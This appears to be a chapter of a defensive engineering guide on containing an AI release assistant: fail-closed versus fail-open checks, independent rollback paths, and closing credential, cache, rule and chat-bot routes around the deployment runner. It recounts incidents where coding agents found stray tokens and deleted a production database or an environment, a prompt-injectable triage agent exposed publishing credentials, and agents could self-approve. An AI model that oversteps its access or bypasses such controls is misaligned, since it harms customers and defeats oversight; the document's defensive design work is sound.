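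The automation had no sanity checks on the commands it sent, and it wiped the machines in less than an hour. The team responded by adding more sanity checks and some rate limiting, according to notes on the book's automation chapter by Coding Blocks, a programming podcast. A sanity check could have refused a filter that matched everything, and a rate limit could have given the engineers time to notice after the first few machines.

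This defect is easy to write. In Python, an empty list counts as false, so the following code applies the filter only if there is something in it:

```python
if servers:
    query = query.limit_to(servers)
```

The query covers only the servers in its list, unless the list is empty, in which case it covers every server. The release assistant's restart job could fail this way if somebody renamed a label in the inventory and the lookup for search servers returned nothing. The runner should refuse the job as soon as it gets an empty result, before passing that result to another program.

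A missing value can cause other automation errors. Google engineers had left the first disk of each machine in a storage cluster unused to make the cluster respond faster. A year later, a program treated an unused first disk as proof that a machine held no data, and wiped all the cluster's data, which amounted to several petabytes (millions of gigabytes). Google had live copies elsewhere. The program should have required a record that somebody had released a machine before wiping it.

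### A faulty audit tool at Facebook

Facebook had the kind of check that Google's automation lacked, and still lost its whole network for about six hours on 4 October 2021. Its engineers often take parts of the backbone, the network that links its data centres, offline for maintenance. Facebook (2021) says that during one such job, somebody issued a command meant to assess available capacity, which instead took down every connection in the backbone. Facebook's tool for auditing commands should have stopped it, but the tool had a bug.

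Facebook's name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into addresses, could then no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew the announcements that tell other networks how to reach the name servers. This was presumably a sensible precaution for a single site with a bad connection, but every site did it at once, so the rest of the internet couldn't find Facebook even though the name servers were still working. Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, adds that the same fault affected the company's internal tools.

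Repair was slow partly because engineers had to get past other safeguards, the physical and system security around the equipment, to restore the backbone, as techyes' *Facebook dns bgp outage backbone maintenance* (2021) recounts. They then brought services back gradually, because switching everything on at once might have caused more crashes.

Facebook didn't explain the bug in its audit tool. When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked about the tool, the company said it had nothing to add. The tool may have crashed and let the command through, in which case failing closed would have prevented the outage. Or it may have completed its check and wrongly found the command safe, which a rule about incomplete checks wouldn't have prevented.

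Guarding against a wrong answer takes a second check of a different kind. One example from Perot and Schulman is a rule that no more than 1% of a data centre's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, may be sent for decommissioning in any hour. Applying the rule requires no judgement about whether a request is sensible, but removing all the load balancers would take at least 100 hours. Google had reason to want this limit because a script for retiring old switches had once matched all of the company's load balancers after the underlying data changed. They kept working only because the change hadn't reached them.

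A similar limit on backbone links might have contained Facebook's command if it had counted the links going down. A limit based on the command's purpose would have missed it, because the command was meant only to measure capacity. The runner's limit on restarts should likewise count the servers that actually restart, including during a deployment.

### Google Cloud's outage of June 2025

Failing closed also has a drawback, which affected Google's cloud customers on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a company whose online checkout depended on Google Cloud, reproduces Google's full incident report. Every request to a Google Cloud API goes through a system that checks whether the customer has permission and is within quota, the limit on how much they may use. A program called Service Control is part of that system.

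On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The gradual release didn't expose the fault in the new code, which ran only after a certain kind of policy change. Two weeks later, according to Google (2025), an automated quota update inserted a policy with blank fields. The policy reached every region within seconds, and because the new code couldn't handle the blanks, Service Control repeatedly crashed and restarted worldwide. Google reports that the outage lasted three hours.

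Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had a switch for turning off the faulty part, and finished applying it everywhere about 40 minutes after the incident began. In the largest regions, all the copies of Service Control then restarted together and overloaded the database they read from. One region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. The copies had no randomized exponential backoff, in which each program waits a random and growing time before trying again. An assistant that receives a temporary refusal should also wait in this way.

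Google committed to restructuring Service Control so that it fails open, meaning requests continue when a check breaks. This is clearly right for quotas, because Google loses only some capacity if a few customers exceed their limits for an hour, whereas refusing everyone stops thousands of businesses from working. But the published commitment doesn't distinguish quotas from permission checks. Hopefully Google doesn't intend it to cover both, because a crashed permission check could then let strangers read customers' files.

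Google could also have avoided the outage without failing open. A program that tests a new policy before adopting it can reject a bad one and continue with the last good one. The company's runner should treat its list of jobs this way, so that a misplaced comma in the file doesn't stop all deployments. The old list may permit a job that engineers were trying to remove, so the runner should alert somebody immediately when it rejects a new one.

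### Does the argument carry over to deployment?

Refusing new deployments by default mostly doesn't disrupt service. A shop loses a sale when a payment request fails, but if the runner refuses to put b24 of search on production, customers continue to use b23. Similarly, Google reported that its own outage did not affect existing streaming or rented infrastructure, so much of what was already running carried on. A refusal usually delays something customers haven't seen yet by an hour or two. The main exception is an urgent security fix, which an engineer can handle through emergency access.

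Refusing a rollback is different because it leaves the faulty version running. Suppose a new payments build double-charges 20 customers a minute. If the runner refuses to roll back for 43 minutes, about 860 more customers are charged twice.

*Emergency Response* describes how a fast rollback limited an outage at Google. An engineer released a configuration change that made nearly all of the company's public systems crash repeatedly. The same engineer saw colleagues complaining about network access, guessed the cause, and reversed the change within five minutes. Google credits luck, since following those messages wasn't a normal part of a release. Much of Google's troubleshooting software depended on programs that were crashing. If the rollback had needed approval through one of those programs, it might have had to wait for the outage to end.

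A rollback can also fail for reasons unrelated to permission. In another incident from the same chapter, engineers blocked access to a test database and then couldn't reverse the change, because nobody had tried the reversal in a test environment. They restored access within an hour using another method they had tested. Google now requires thorough testing of rollback procedures before large tests of this kind.

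### Two rollback paths

Some arithmetic shows how much a second way to roll back is worth. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes. A runner that is available 99.9% of the time is unavailable for 0.1% of them:

0.001 × 43,200 = 43.2 minutes

This is an average. The runner might work perfectly for four months and then fail for three hours.

Suppose the company has a second rollback path that is also available 99.9% of the time, and that the two fail independently. The chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. A 30-day month has 2,592,000 seconds, so the company would have no way to roll back for about 2.6 seconds a month.

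That figure depends almost entirely on independence. If some of each path's downtime comes from causes that stop both, that shared part goes straight into the total:

| Share of each path's downtime with a common cause | Time per month with no way to roll back |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 seconds |
| 1% | 28 seconds |
| 10% | 4 minutes 21 seconds |
| 50% | 21 minutes 37 seconds |
| All | 43 minutes 12 seconds |

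If a common cause accounts for even a tenth of the downtime, the gap is a hundred times longer than the simple calculation gives. The share is probably higher for two paths that one team built on one cloud provider.

A power failure in London in October 2026 shows how backups can fail together. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the data centre had two main electricity feeds, and engineers had disconnected one for repairs. When the other failed, either of two controllers, installed in case one broke, should have started the generators. But they ran identical logic and shared sensors, which measured voltage on the far side of the disconnected switch. Both therefore registered a healthy supply, and neither started the generators. Staff tried to switch to another supply remotely, but the same false reading blocked them. The batteries ran out, and the disruption lasted over six hours.

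Other outages in this section had the same weakness. Google's status page for cloud customers went down with the services it reported on, so the first notice appeared about an hour late. During its outage, Cloudflare advised customers to restore their prefixes through its dashboard. Laravel (2026) couldn't do this because the prefixes its hosting service depended on were locked in the withdrawn state. Its own customers couldn't start new deployments until Cloudflare intervened.

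Rollbacks make the problem worse because a company needs one when something has just broken, and the same failure may have disabled the runner. If the accounts service handles engineers' logins and a bad build of it prevents anyone from logging in, both paths are useless when the company needs to roll back.

To make the second path more independent, the company can run it on different machines with a different network connection, login system and set of credentials, and keep copies of the previous builds there. Ideally it would also use different code, but a second program is hard to justify maintaining for something used twice a year. The second path is another route to production, so it needs the same rules as the first. It should apply them from its own signed copy of the approved list, because with a live connection to the first runner's list, one failure could affect both paths. It can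 have just one job, which returns a service to its previous approved build. Engineers should use it for a real rollback on staging every month. After the Friday outage, Google found that its backup tools had worked well but that engineers needed more practice with them.

### Which operations may fail open

An operation may fail open only if it returns a service to a state that engineers have already approved, if they can undo it, and if refusing it is likely to do more harm than running it by mistake. Even then, the runner may skip only human approval. It must still check the requester's identity, that the job exists and that the build is the right one, and it must stay within its rate limits. It can do this without relying on other systems if it stores the keys, the allowlist and the history locally.

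For the three jobs, with the approval service down, the rule works out as follows:

| Job | Answer on production | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| deploy | Refuse | None |
| rollback | Go ahead | Once per service, only to the previous build, and only if the runner's signed copy of the approved list is less than a day old |
| restart | Go ahead | One batch, on the build that is already running |

Someone who wanted to return payments to an older, vulnerable build could try to take down the approval service and then feed the assistant a false report. The runner should therefore go ahead with a rollback only if its own health checks show that the payments service is failing, regardless of what is in the assistant's request. This will sometimes block a rollback the company badly needs, such as when a build charges people twice but passes its health checks, and an engineer will have to do it by hand.

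## Close the other ways to reach deployment

The list of 56 requests limits the release assistant only if the assistant has no other way to change production. If a forgotten file on its machine contains a password for the company's cloud account, the assistant can deploy anything without sending the runner a request, and the runner's log will show nothing unusual. Engineers can find the routes into the runner by reading its code, but routes around it are harder to find because they go through files, caches and network services that nobody thinks of as part of deployment.

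An inspection for them has four parts:

| Part | What to list | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Every key, token and open login that the assistant's account can read | Any that can change production, whatever its purpose |
| Shared state | Everything the assistant can write, and everything the privileged processes read | Anything on both lists, apart from the requests themselves |
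| Rules | The files and settings that decide what the runner accepts and who may call it | Any that the assistant can change without a review |
| Services | Every network service the assistant can contact, with that service's own connections and permissions | Any that could change production or reach the internet for the assistant |

The engineer doing the inspection should log in as the assistant and work from its machine, because the company's diagrams show only the access that engineers meant to give the assistant. They won't include a token that somebody saved on the machine and forgot.

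### Credentials it can find

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted its database. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database on 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Crane, describes an agent that encountered a mismatched credential during a routine task in staging. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of stored data, and searched for a token that would let it do so. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted deleting volumes, and Railway's API carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine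 seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that nobody had asked it to delete a database. The two companies disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says every Railway token effectively gave full access. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious, and that PocketOS ended up with the broadest kind.

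Railway's *Public API* lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one environment within a project, so Crane seems to be wrong that tokens couldn't be limited to an environment. But it mentions no way to limit these tokens to particular operations, so he is probably right that PocketOS couldn't have made one only for domain operations. A token limited to the production environment might well have let the agent delete the same volume.

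Railway recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a 27 April post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Crane had believed the backups were gone too, but according to Abdelwahab the deletion had only made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disaster.

Railway then changed its API so that customers can undo any deletion for 48 hours, as they already could in its dashboard. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how customers create tokens. Another customer had already lost a volume on 13 April because of the difference between the API and the dashboard. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explains that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

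The 48-hour delay is a good fix for deletions, but it doesn't limit what the token can do. An agent that found the same token today could presumably still use it to deploy a bad build, and undoing that two days later wouldn't help customers the build had charged twice. Abdelwahab also recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because if the old token were still on the disk, an agent could ignore the fixed tools and call the API directly, as this one did.

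The engineer should look for credentials in everything the release assistant's account can read, including other projects' files, environment variables, the settings of command-line tools, command histories, logs and old versions of the source code, where a secret remains after somebody deletes it from the current version. The engineer should then find out from the provider what each credential permits, because its name usually describes only its intended use. If the assistant needs to change domains, the company can add a job for that and keep the token with the runner.

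### State it shares with privileged processes

A component with no useful credentials can still affect deployment through something that a privileged process reads. Cline, an open-source coding agent, had this problem in its release system. In December 2025, the project added a workflow in which an AI agent sorted incoming GitHub issues (Rizwan, 2026, *Post-mortem*). Any GitHub user could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands while analysing it.

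The sorting workflow could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't change any code, so a reviewer who checked only its permissions would have found nothing wrong. However, it shared a cache (a store of files that workflows reuse to save time) with the nightly release workflow, which had the credentials for publishing Cline. An outsider who took control of the sorting agent could therefore influence the release workflow and get those credentials.

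Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until he published it 39 days later. It then removed the workflows within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. Somebody deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which people install Cline's command-line program. The registry's management page showed no active tokens, so the mistake went unnoticed. On 17 February, an unauthorized party used the remaining token to publish a new version of the program.

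The harm was small, but whoever had the token could have published something much worse. The new version differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added step that installed an unrelated, harmless program. Cline replaced it after about eight hours, and an audit of every release since December found no other unauthorized version.

Cline removed the AI workflows and stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. Any future AI workflow will be read-only and have no shell. Publishing no longer uses a long-lived token, and staff who replace a credential must now test that the old one has stopped working. Releases are probably slower without the cache. An alternative is to keep separate caches for trusted and untrusted work, if the separation is reliable. GitHub does this with the notes its agents save.

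The company can look for the same problem by comparing what the assistant can write with what the runner reads. This comparison has to include indirect connections. Suppose the assistant can write to the cache of software packages that the build system uses:

```text
release assistant → package cache → build system → approved build → runner
```

The runner never reads the package cache, so a direct comparison finds nothing. But an altered package would become part of the next build, which would still have a correct digest and a valid signature because the build system produced it.

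To find such chains, the engineer can start with a list that contains only the assistant, then add every process that reads anything a listed process can write. A process stays off the list if it checks what it reads against a record that no listed process can change. The engineer repeats this until no more processes qualify. If the build system, the signing service or the runner ends up on the list, the company needs to separate the shared state or add a check.

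### Rules it can edit

The assistant can't edit the job list, and it shouldn't be able to edit anything else that determines what the runner accepts. Quarry Systems' *ADR-0005*, a design decision for software in which one AI agent assigns work to others, gives a sound general rule. People, or an automated process whose changes people review, decide what each worker is, what it can do and what it can access. The assigning agent can only choose among existing workers and permissions, and an automated check on its list of tools enforces this.

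Quarry Systems gives three reasons for not letting agents create new capabilities. An agent that reads a planted instruction might create a permission for dangerous commands. It might also copy the planted text into another agent's standing instructions, where it would affect every later run. Finally, any secret an agent registers is likely to remain in its conversation logs. The drawback is that an agent can't create a new capability even when it has a good reason to.

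For the release assistant, the rules include the job list, the approval policy, the workflow files, the runner's code, the firewall settings and the inventory labels that determine which servers belong to search. They also include the file that lists who must review changes to the other rules. If the assistant could remove the payments team from that file, it could later get a payments job approved without that team.

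The simplest arrangement is to keep the rules in a separate repository that the assistant's account can't write to. The assistant may have good reason to propose changes to the storefront's code. If the job list is in the same repository, an engineer reviewing a long storefront change could miss one altered line in the list. Engineers should review all these files the same way they review the job list, and a second AI agent that the assistant can instruct doesn't count as a reviewer.

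Sometimes an agent has to write part of the configuration. Version 0.41 of Obelisk, a system for running workflows, divides the configuration between two files (Obelisk, 2026). An operator writes the server's policy, and an agent may write the file for an individual deployment. The system permits only what both files allow. For example, if the operator allows connections to A and B and the agent asks for B and C, the deployment can connect only to B. If the operator leaves out the list of permitted web hosts, the deployment can't contact any. This is safer than GitHub's rule for repositories, where an operation's own list replaces the general one and can permit things the general one doesn't.

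A recorded hash lets the runner detect a change that nobody reviewed. When engineers approve a new version of the rules, the review system calculates the SHA-256 hash of the files and stores it where only that system can write. The runner calculates the hash again whenever it loads the rules. If the two don't match, it keeps the last approved version and alerts an engineer. It can also write the hash beside each job in its log:

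```json
{"job": "restart", "service": "search", "environment": "staging", "rules": "sha256:41d7...", "result": "done"}
```

If somebody asks in June why the runner accepted a request in April, an investigator can find the exact rules that were in force.

The hash is useful only if the agent can't replace it. Obelisk has a command that checks a deployment file before submission and can optionally recalculate the file's hashes and update one of its lists of permitted programs. This is convenient while the agent is still writing the file, but once the agent can run the command, a matching hash no longer shows that anyone approved the contents. The agent is then limited only by the operator's policy, which it can't edit.

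### Services it may contact

Companies often restrict an agent's network access to a list of approved services, which they choose mostly by considering what data could leave through each one. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) points out that each service also has its own connections and permissions, which anyone who takes control of the service can use. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI similarly concluded in its technical report that blocking direct internet access is insufficient if agents can reach shared services that offer an indirect way out.

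A service that is working as designed can still give an automated component a way to deploy. Suppose the company lets the release assistant post in the engineers' chat to report what it has done. The same chat has a bot, added years ago, that deploys a build when a member types a short message. The bot has its own deployment credentials and accepts messages from any member, which now includes the assistant. The assistant could make the bot a confused deputy by typing that message, and the deployment would bypass the runner.

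The engineer should therefore check what each service on the list can do with its own permissions, and which of those actions a message from the assistant can trigger. Often the best fix is to remove the assistant's access to the service. The release assistant reads test results and error reports, so it has no obvious need to install software packages. If it doesn't install any, it doesn't need access to the company's package proxy, a server that fetches packages from the internet for machines that can't fetch them directly.

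Some agents do need such a proxy, and GitLab recommends four precautions:

- The proxy should accept only the kinds of request that a download needs, and refuse any to its administration, configuration or token functions.
- It should be able to contact only the package registries it serves, so that taking control of it doesn't give access to the whole internet.
- Staff should monitor it for unusual traffic, such as connections that stay open, large outgoing transfers or many requests for packages that don't exist. This is easier than it sounds because normal traffic to a package proxy is monotonous.
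- The company should protect any internal service that an untrusted program can reach as if that service were open to the internet.

Many companies leave internal services with weak passwords and old software because only employees can reach them. That reason no longer holds when an agent reads text from outsiders, because they may be able to use the agent to attack any service it is allowed to reach. Each of those services then has to be secured, which can take a lot of work, so it helps to keep the list of allowed services short.

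### Credentials that only the runner can get

Once the company has closed these gaps, it still has to give the runner credentials. The safer method is for the runner to prove its identity at the start of each job and receive a credential that expires soon afterwards. A long-lived token in a file on the runner's machine would also work, but anyone who copied it could use it from elsewhere for months.

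Suppose the company's deployments run as a GitHub workflow. When the workflow starts, it can request an identity token from GitHub, which is a signed statement in a standard format called OpenID Connect. The token contains claims, which are facts such as the repository, branch and workflow file. The workflow sends the token to the cloud provider and requests a role, a named set of permissions in the company's cloud account. The provider checks GitHub's signature and compares the claims with the role's conditions. If they match, the provider issues an access token that, according to GitHub, is valid for a single job and then expires.

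The conditions determine who can get the credential. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* warns that a role needs at least one condition, because otherwise untrusted repositories could request access tokens for it. A condition on the repository alone is still too broad. Terrateam's *Hardening AWS OIDC* explains that it lets every workflow in the repository use the role, including one added in a malicious proposed change. Binding the role to a single workflow file prevents other workflows from using it.

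To do this, the company can put its deployment steps in a reusable workflow, which other workflows call instead of keeping their own copies. GitHub lets administrators base the conditions on that workflow. They can add its path to the subject, the claim that providers usually check. For production, the subject might look like this:

```text
repo:shop@1234/releases@5678:environment:production:job_workflow_ref:shop/deploy-rules/.github/workflows/deploy.yml@refs/heads/main
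```

The role accepts only workflow runs from the `releases` repository that use the production environment and the `deploy.yml` file on the main branch of `deploy-rules`. It should match the whole text exactly, because a loose pattern could repeat the mistake in the CodeBuild filters. AWS (2026) announced in February that roles can also check several GitHub claims separately.

The numbers in the subject identify the organization and the repository. Without them, a stranger could register the company's GitHub name if the company gave it up, then create a repository with the same subject. GitHub includes the numbers by default for repositories created after 15 July 2026. Older repositories keep the old format until somebody opts in, renames them or transfers them.

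The identity token can also contain the commit hash of the workflow file, so the company can record which version of the deployment steps received the credential.

Short-lived credentials complicate long jobs. A one-hour credential would expire before a gradual deployment to 40 servers finished. The runner could request a longer-lived one, but requesting a new credential for each batch is better because the cloud provider then rechecks the conditions each time.

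This kind of identity shows which workflow is running, not that the run is harmless. NHIMG, an industry group concerned with the identities of software and machines, calls the token "proof of workflow execution, not proof of safe intent". Even with Cline's new publishing method, the release workflow could publish altered software with a valid identity if it still read a cache that outsiders could influence. Removing the cache prevents that, and short-lived credentials leave no old token for somebody to overlook.

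### Targets that refuse other callers

The production servers should accept deployments only from the runner's role. If they accept any valid credential from the company's cloud account, anyone with such a credential can bypass the runner. Google configured its production servers similarly when it introduced the Tool Proxy.

On AWS, administrators can apply the same GitHub conditions in a resource control policy, which limits access across a whole organization even if one team writes a loose condition on its own role. The servers can also accept connections only from the runner's network address. That check is weak by itself, since any other program on the runner's machine would pass it, but it makes a stolen credential harder to use from elsewhere.

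Before the servers start refusing callers that aren't on their list, the company should log every caller for a few weeks. It may well find the chat bot, an engineer's old script and a monthly task that nobody remembers writing. The company should turn each of these into a job, move it behind the runner or shut it down. The separate path for rollbacks needs its own entry on the servers' list, or it will fail the first time the runner is down.

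### Credential proxies

A credential proxy adds a key or token to a program's outgoing requests without exposing it to the program. In Obelisk's system, the program holds a placeholder, and the system substitutes the real secret only in requests to approved hosts and only in the parts of the request specified in the configuration. The operator can also restrict which addresses on a host the program may call.

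In an interview in *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends combining such a proxy with short-lived credentials. For services that accept only fixed keys, he considers a proxy the only way to keep the key from the agent. He also warns against leaving a refresh token within the agent's reach, because it can obtain new short-lived tokens and so amounts to a long-lived secret.

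Thakker has seen proxies go wrong in several ways. A proxy that adds credentials to any request is a confused deputy. One that passes the caller's token on to the next service creates another place to steal it. If all agents share a credential behind the proxy, nobody can tell from the logs which agent made a request. Storing the secrets on the agent's machine only moves them. This is one vendor's opinion, but the first point follows directly from Hardy's compiler, which also held an authority that its callers could use but never saw.

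The PocketOS deletion shows why the proxy's rules matter. If a proxy had held the Railway token and added it to every request for Railway's API, the agent would never have found the token, but its request to delete the volume would still have gone through. A proxy that accepted only requests to add or remove a domain would have refused the deletion.

The release assistant could read test results and error reports through a credential proxy with a read-only rule. For deployments, the proxy would have to repeat the runner's checks on the service, the build, the approval and the rate of requests, so it should hold no deployment credentials.

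## Handle requests outside the list

Once the company has closed the other ways to reach production, some legitimate work will have no way through. The release assistant can't decide alone that a payments build is ready for customers, it has no job for clearing out stale search results, and it can do nothing when the runner is down. A person has to deal with each of these, in one of three ways:

| Situation | Answer | Example |
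|---|---|---|
| A job exists, but using it takes judgement | A person approves that one request | Putting a new build of payments on production |
| No job exists, and the same need keeps coming back | Engineers add a job | Clearing the search cache after each catalogue update |
| Customers are suffering harm now, and the normal path is broken or too slow | A person uses emergency access | The runner is down while payments charges people twice |

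If no job exists and the need probably won't recur, an engineer can do the work by hand after a colleague approves the exact command, as with Google's Tool Proxy. Adding a job would create a lasting permission for a one-time need. The assistant may report any of these needs, but only people can have emergency access.

### What an approval has to contain

An approval should apply to one exact request. For a payments deployment, the approval service could sign a record like this and send it to the runner:

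```json
{
  "job": "deploy",
  "arguments": {"service": "payments", "environment": "production", "build": "sha256:c07e..."},
  "requester": "release-assistant",
  "request_id": "r-20418",
  "approver": "engineer-17",
  "start_before": "2026-11-20T15:30:00Z",
  "uses": 1
}
```

The runner compares the record with the request and refuses if anything differs. Leaving out a field would let the approval cover something the engineer never considered:

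| Field | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Job name | An approval to restart payments also permits a deployment |
| Exact arguments | An approval for staging works on production |
| Build digest | Somebody replaces the build after the engineer has looked at it |
| Requester | Another program finds the approval and uses it |
| Expiry | The assistant uses Tuesday's approval on Friday, after a test has found a fault |
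| Single use | Engineers roll back a bad build, and a retry deploys it again |

The runner should mark the approval as used before it starts the job. If the runner crashes between those two steps, the engineer has to approve the request again, which is inconvenient but safer than running the job twice. The approval's expiry should apply only to the start of the job. A gradual deployment to 40 servers starts its last batch after 90 minutes, so a 30-minute expiry that applied to every batch would stop the deployment about a third of the way through. The engineer can still withdraw the approval, and the runner checks for that before each batch.

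In InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation*, the gateway returns a pending response, and the agent tries again once an outside system, such as Slack or Jira, has issued a signed approval token. The article's sample policy also contains a mistake that is easy to make with time limits. The text gives the permitted deployment hours in UTC, but the code checks them in New York time, which is four or five hours behind. In the record above, the Z after the time means UTC.

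### Vague requests and requests that change

An engineer can read a request carefully and still approve something they didn't intend. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic also examined dangerous actions that its reviewing model had let through, and in most of them the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said, or an earlier approval of a similar action, as consent.

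If an engineer at the company approved "fix payments", the approval would cover seven different production requests (five deployments, a rollback and a restart), in any order and any number of times. One of those requests might return the payments service to a build with a known security flaw.

A precise request can also change after approval. InfoQ's gateway checks a hash of the planned change before it queues the job, but the sample runner applies whatever configuration is in a folder without comparing it with that hash. Anyone who altered the folder in the meantime could get a different change applied under a valid approval. InfoQ acknowledges this gap, presents the code as a demonstration, and suggests a catalogue of signed plans for real use.

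The company's rollback job has a milder form of this problem because it takes no build argument. An engineer might approve "roll back payments" when the previous build is b23, but if somebody else deploys and rolls back a build before the runner acts, "the previous build" may mean b22. The runner should look up the previous build first, include its digest in the approval request, and refuse to run the job if the previous build has changed by the time the job starts. The runner should do the same for restarts, because the running build can also change.

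### An approver who is separate and can refuse

Requiring approval adds a safeguard only if the assistant can't grant it. This can be hard to ensure because many agents run under the account of the person who started them. Trent (2026), in *One Prompt, Ten Commands*, notes that operating systems and traditional security tools mostly record an agent's actions as that user's own. He also reports figures from BeyondTrust, a security vendor. Of the coding-agent users it observed, 85% had configured at least one MCP server, and those users had 4.35 on average. If one of these servers gives an agent access to the engineer's chat or task tracker, and the company collects approvals there, the agent may be able to approve its own request.

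The approver should have a separate account and confirm each decision with something the agent can't operate, such as a hardware key that a person must touch. At least for payments, the approver also shouldn't be the engineer who asked the assistant for the deployment, since one person's mistake would then pass both request and approval.

The approver must be able to refuse easily. If nobody answers before the request expires, the runner should treat it as refused. After one engineer refuses a request, the runner should also stop the assistant from sending it to another, unless something relevant has changed, such as a new test result. Anthropic's coding agent goes back to asking a person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The runner could similarly stop accepting the assistant's production requests after three refusals in a row and alert somebody.

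The runner should show the approver facts it has looked up itself, such as the current build, the proposed build and the test record, and can put the assistant's argument underneath. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its reviewing model so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, and found that including those messages and the results of the agent's tools made the model worse at catching overeager actions. People may be just as easy to persuade. Amazon reported in March 2026 that one recent incident on its retail site involved an engineer following bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

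### Approving every command or only production jobs

Having a person approve everything the assistant does would be a poor choice for the company, even though it looks cautious, because there are too many requests. In BeyondTrust's data, coding agents requested about 1.28 million shell commands from roughly 132,000 prompts in four weeks, or 9.7 commands per prompt. Some of those commands may never have run, and BeyondTrust is a vendor. *BeyondTrust launches AI agent security with new research* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company published the figures alongside the launch of a product for controlling AI agents. *13 million tool calls*, from another vendor, Elastic, also suggests a high volume. Elastic logged 13 million actions by its own developers' agents on just over 1,100 machines, nearly 12,000 per machine, though its count includes harmless actions such as reading a file.

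Suppose the company's engineers give the assistant 30 prompts a day, each leading to 9.7 commands, and that the work results in four production jobs:

| | Approve every command | Approve only production jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals per day | 291 | 4 |
| Time for each | 20 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Total time | 97 minutes | 20 minutes |

The second arrangement takes about a fifth of the total time but allows fifteen times as long for each decision. Twenty seconds is barely enough to read a long command, while five minutes is enough to open the test record and ask a colleague about it.

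People who see many permission prompts approve most of them. In an August 2026 announcement, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may reject a plan because they want different work done, but they evidently read plans more closely than commands.

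Anthropic also tested this more directly. While 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, it replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care than an engineer guarding a payments system, and they may also get bored faster than employees. Anthropic published the study to support making the model's review the default. Even so, somebody with 291 prompts a day passes the fiftieth early in the morning, and by the afternoon would probably catch few dangerous commands.

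Frequent prompts also drive people to switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. InfoQ similarly warns that teams tend to bypass slow authorization checks.

The release assistant can sensibly run ordinary commands in a sandbox without deployment credentials, perhaps with a model reviewing them, while people review production jobs. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes production changes. Even at four approvals a day, people can start approving out of habit, especially if the last hundred requests were all fine. The company can check for this by occasionally submitting a request that an approver should refuse, with the runner set never to carry it out.

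### The AWS interruption of December 2025

The Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system that customers use, though Amazon disputes much of the story. According to the newspaper's four sources, whose account appears in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers allowed Amazon's Kiro coding agent to make certain changes, and the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers involved hadn't needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

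Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It said the interruption affected only one service in one of 39 regions, Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, and that no customer had asked about the interruption. The company had told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorization by default before acting.

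The newspaper also reported that another Amazon AI tool had been involved in a separate outage. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The Financial Times and Amazon give largely compatible accounts of the December incident, though neither account is ideal, because the newspaper relied on anonymous sources and Amazon sells Kiro. Amazon accepts that the role was too broad, and it made peer review mandatory only after the incident. Whether the engineer or the agent was to blame makes little difference to the design of a runner, though it matters a good deal to Amazon's reputation. Kiro's default prompt wouldn't have provided a second opinion, since it goes to the person using the tool.

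Amazon describes the new safeguard as "mandatory peer review for production access", which could mean that a colleague reviews an engineer's access for the afternoon or reviews each change. An agent working under access approved for the afternoon could still delete an environment, while a colleague reviewing each change would have a chance to stop the deletion. The company's release assistant couldn't submit a deletion for review, because none of its jobs deletes an environment.

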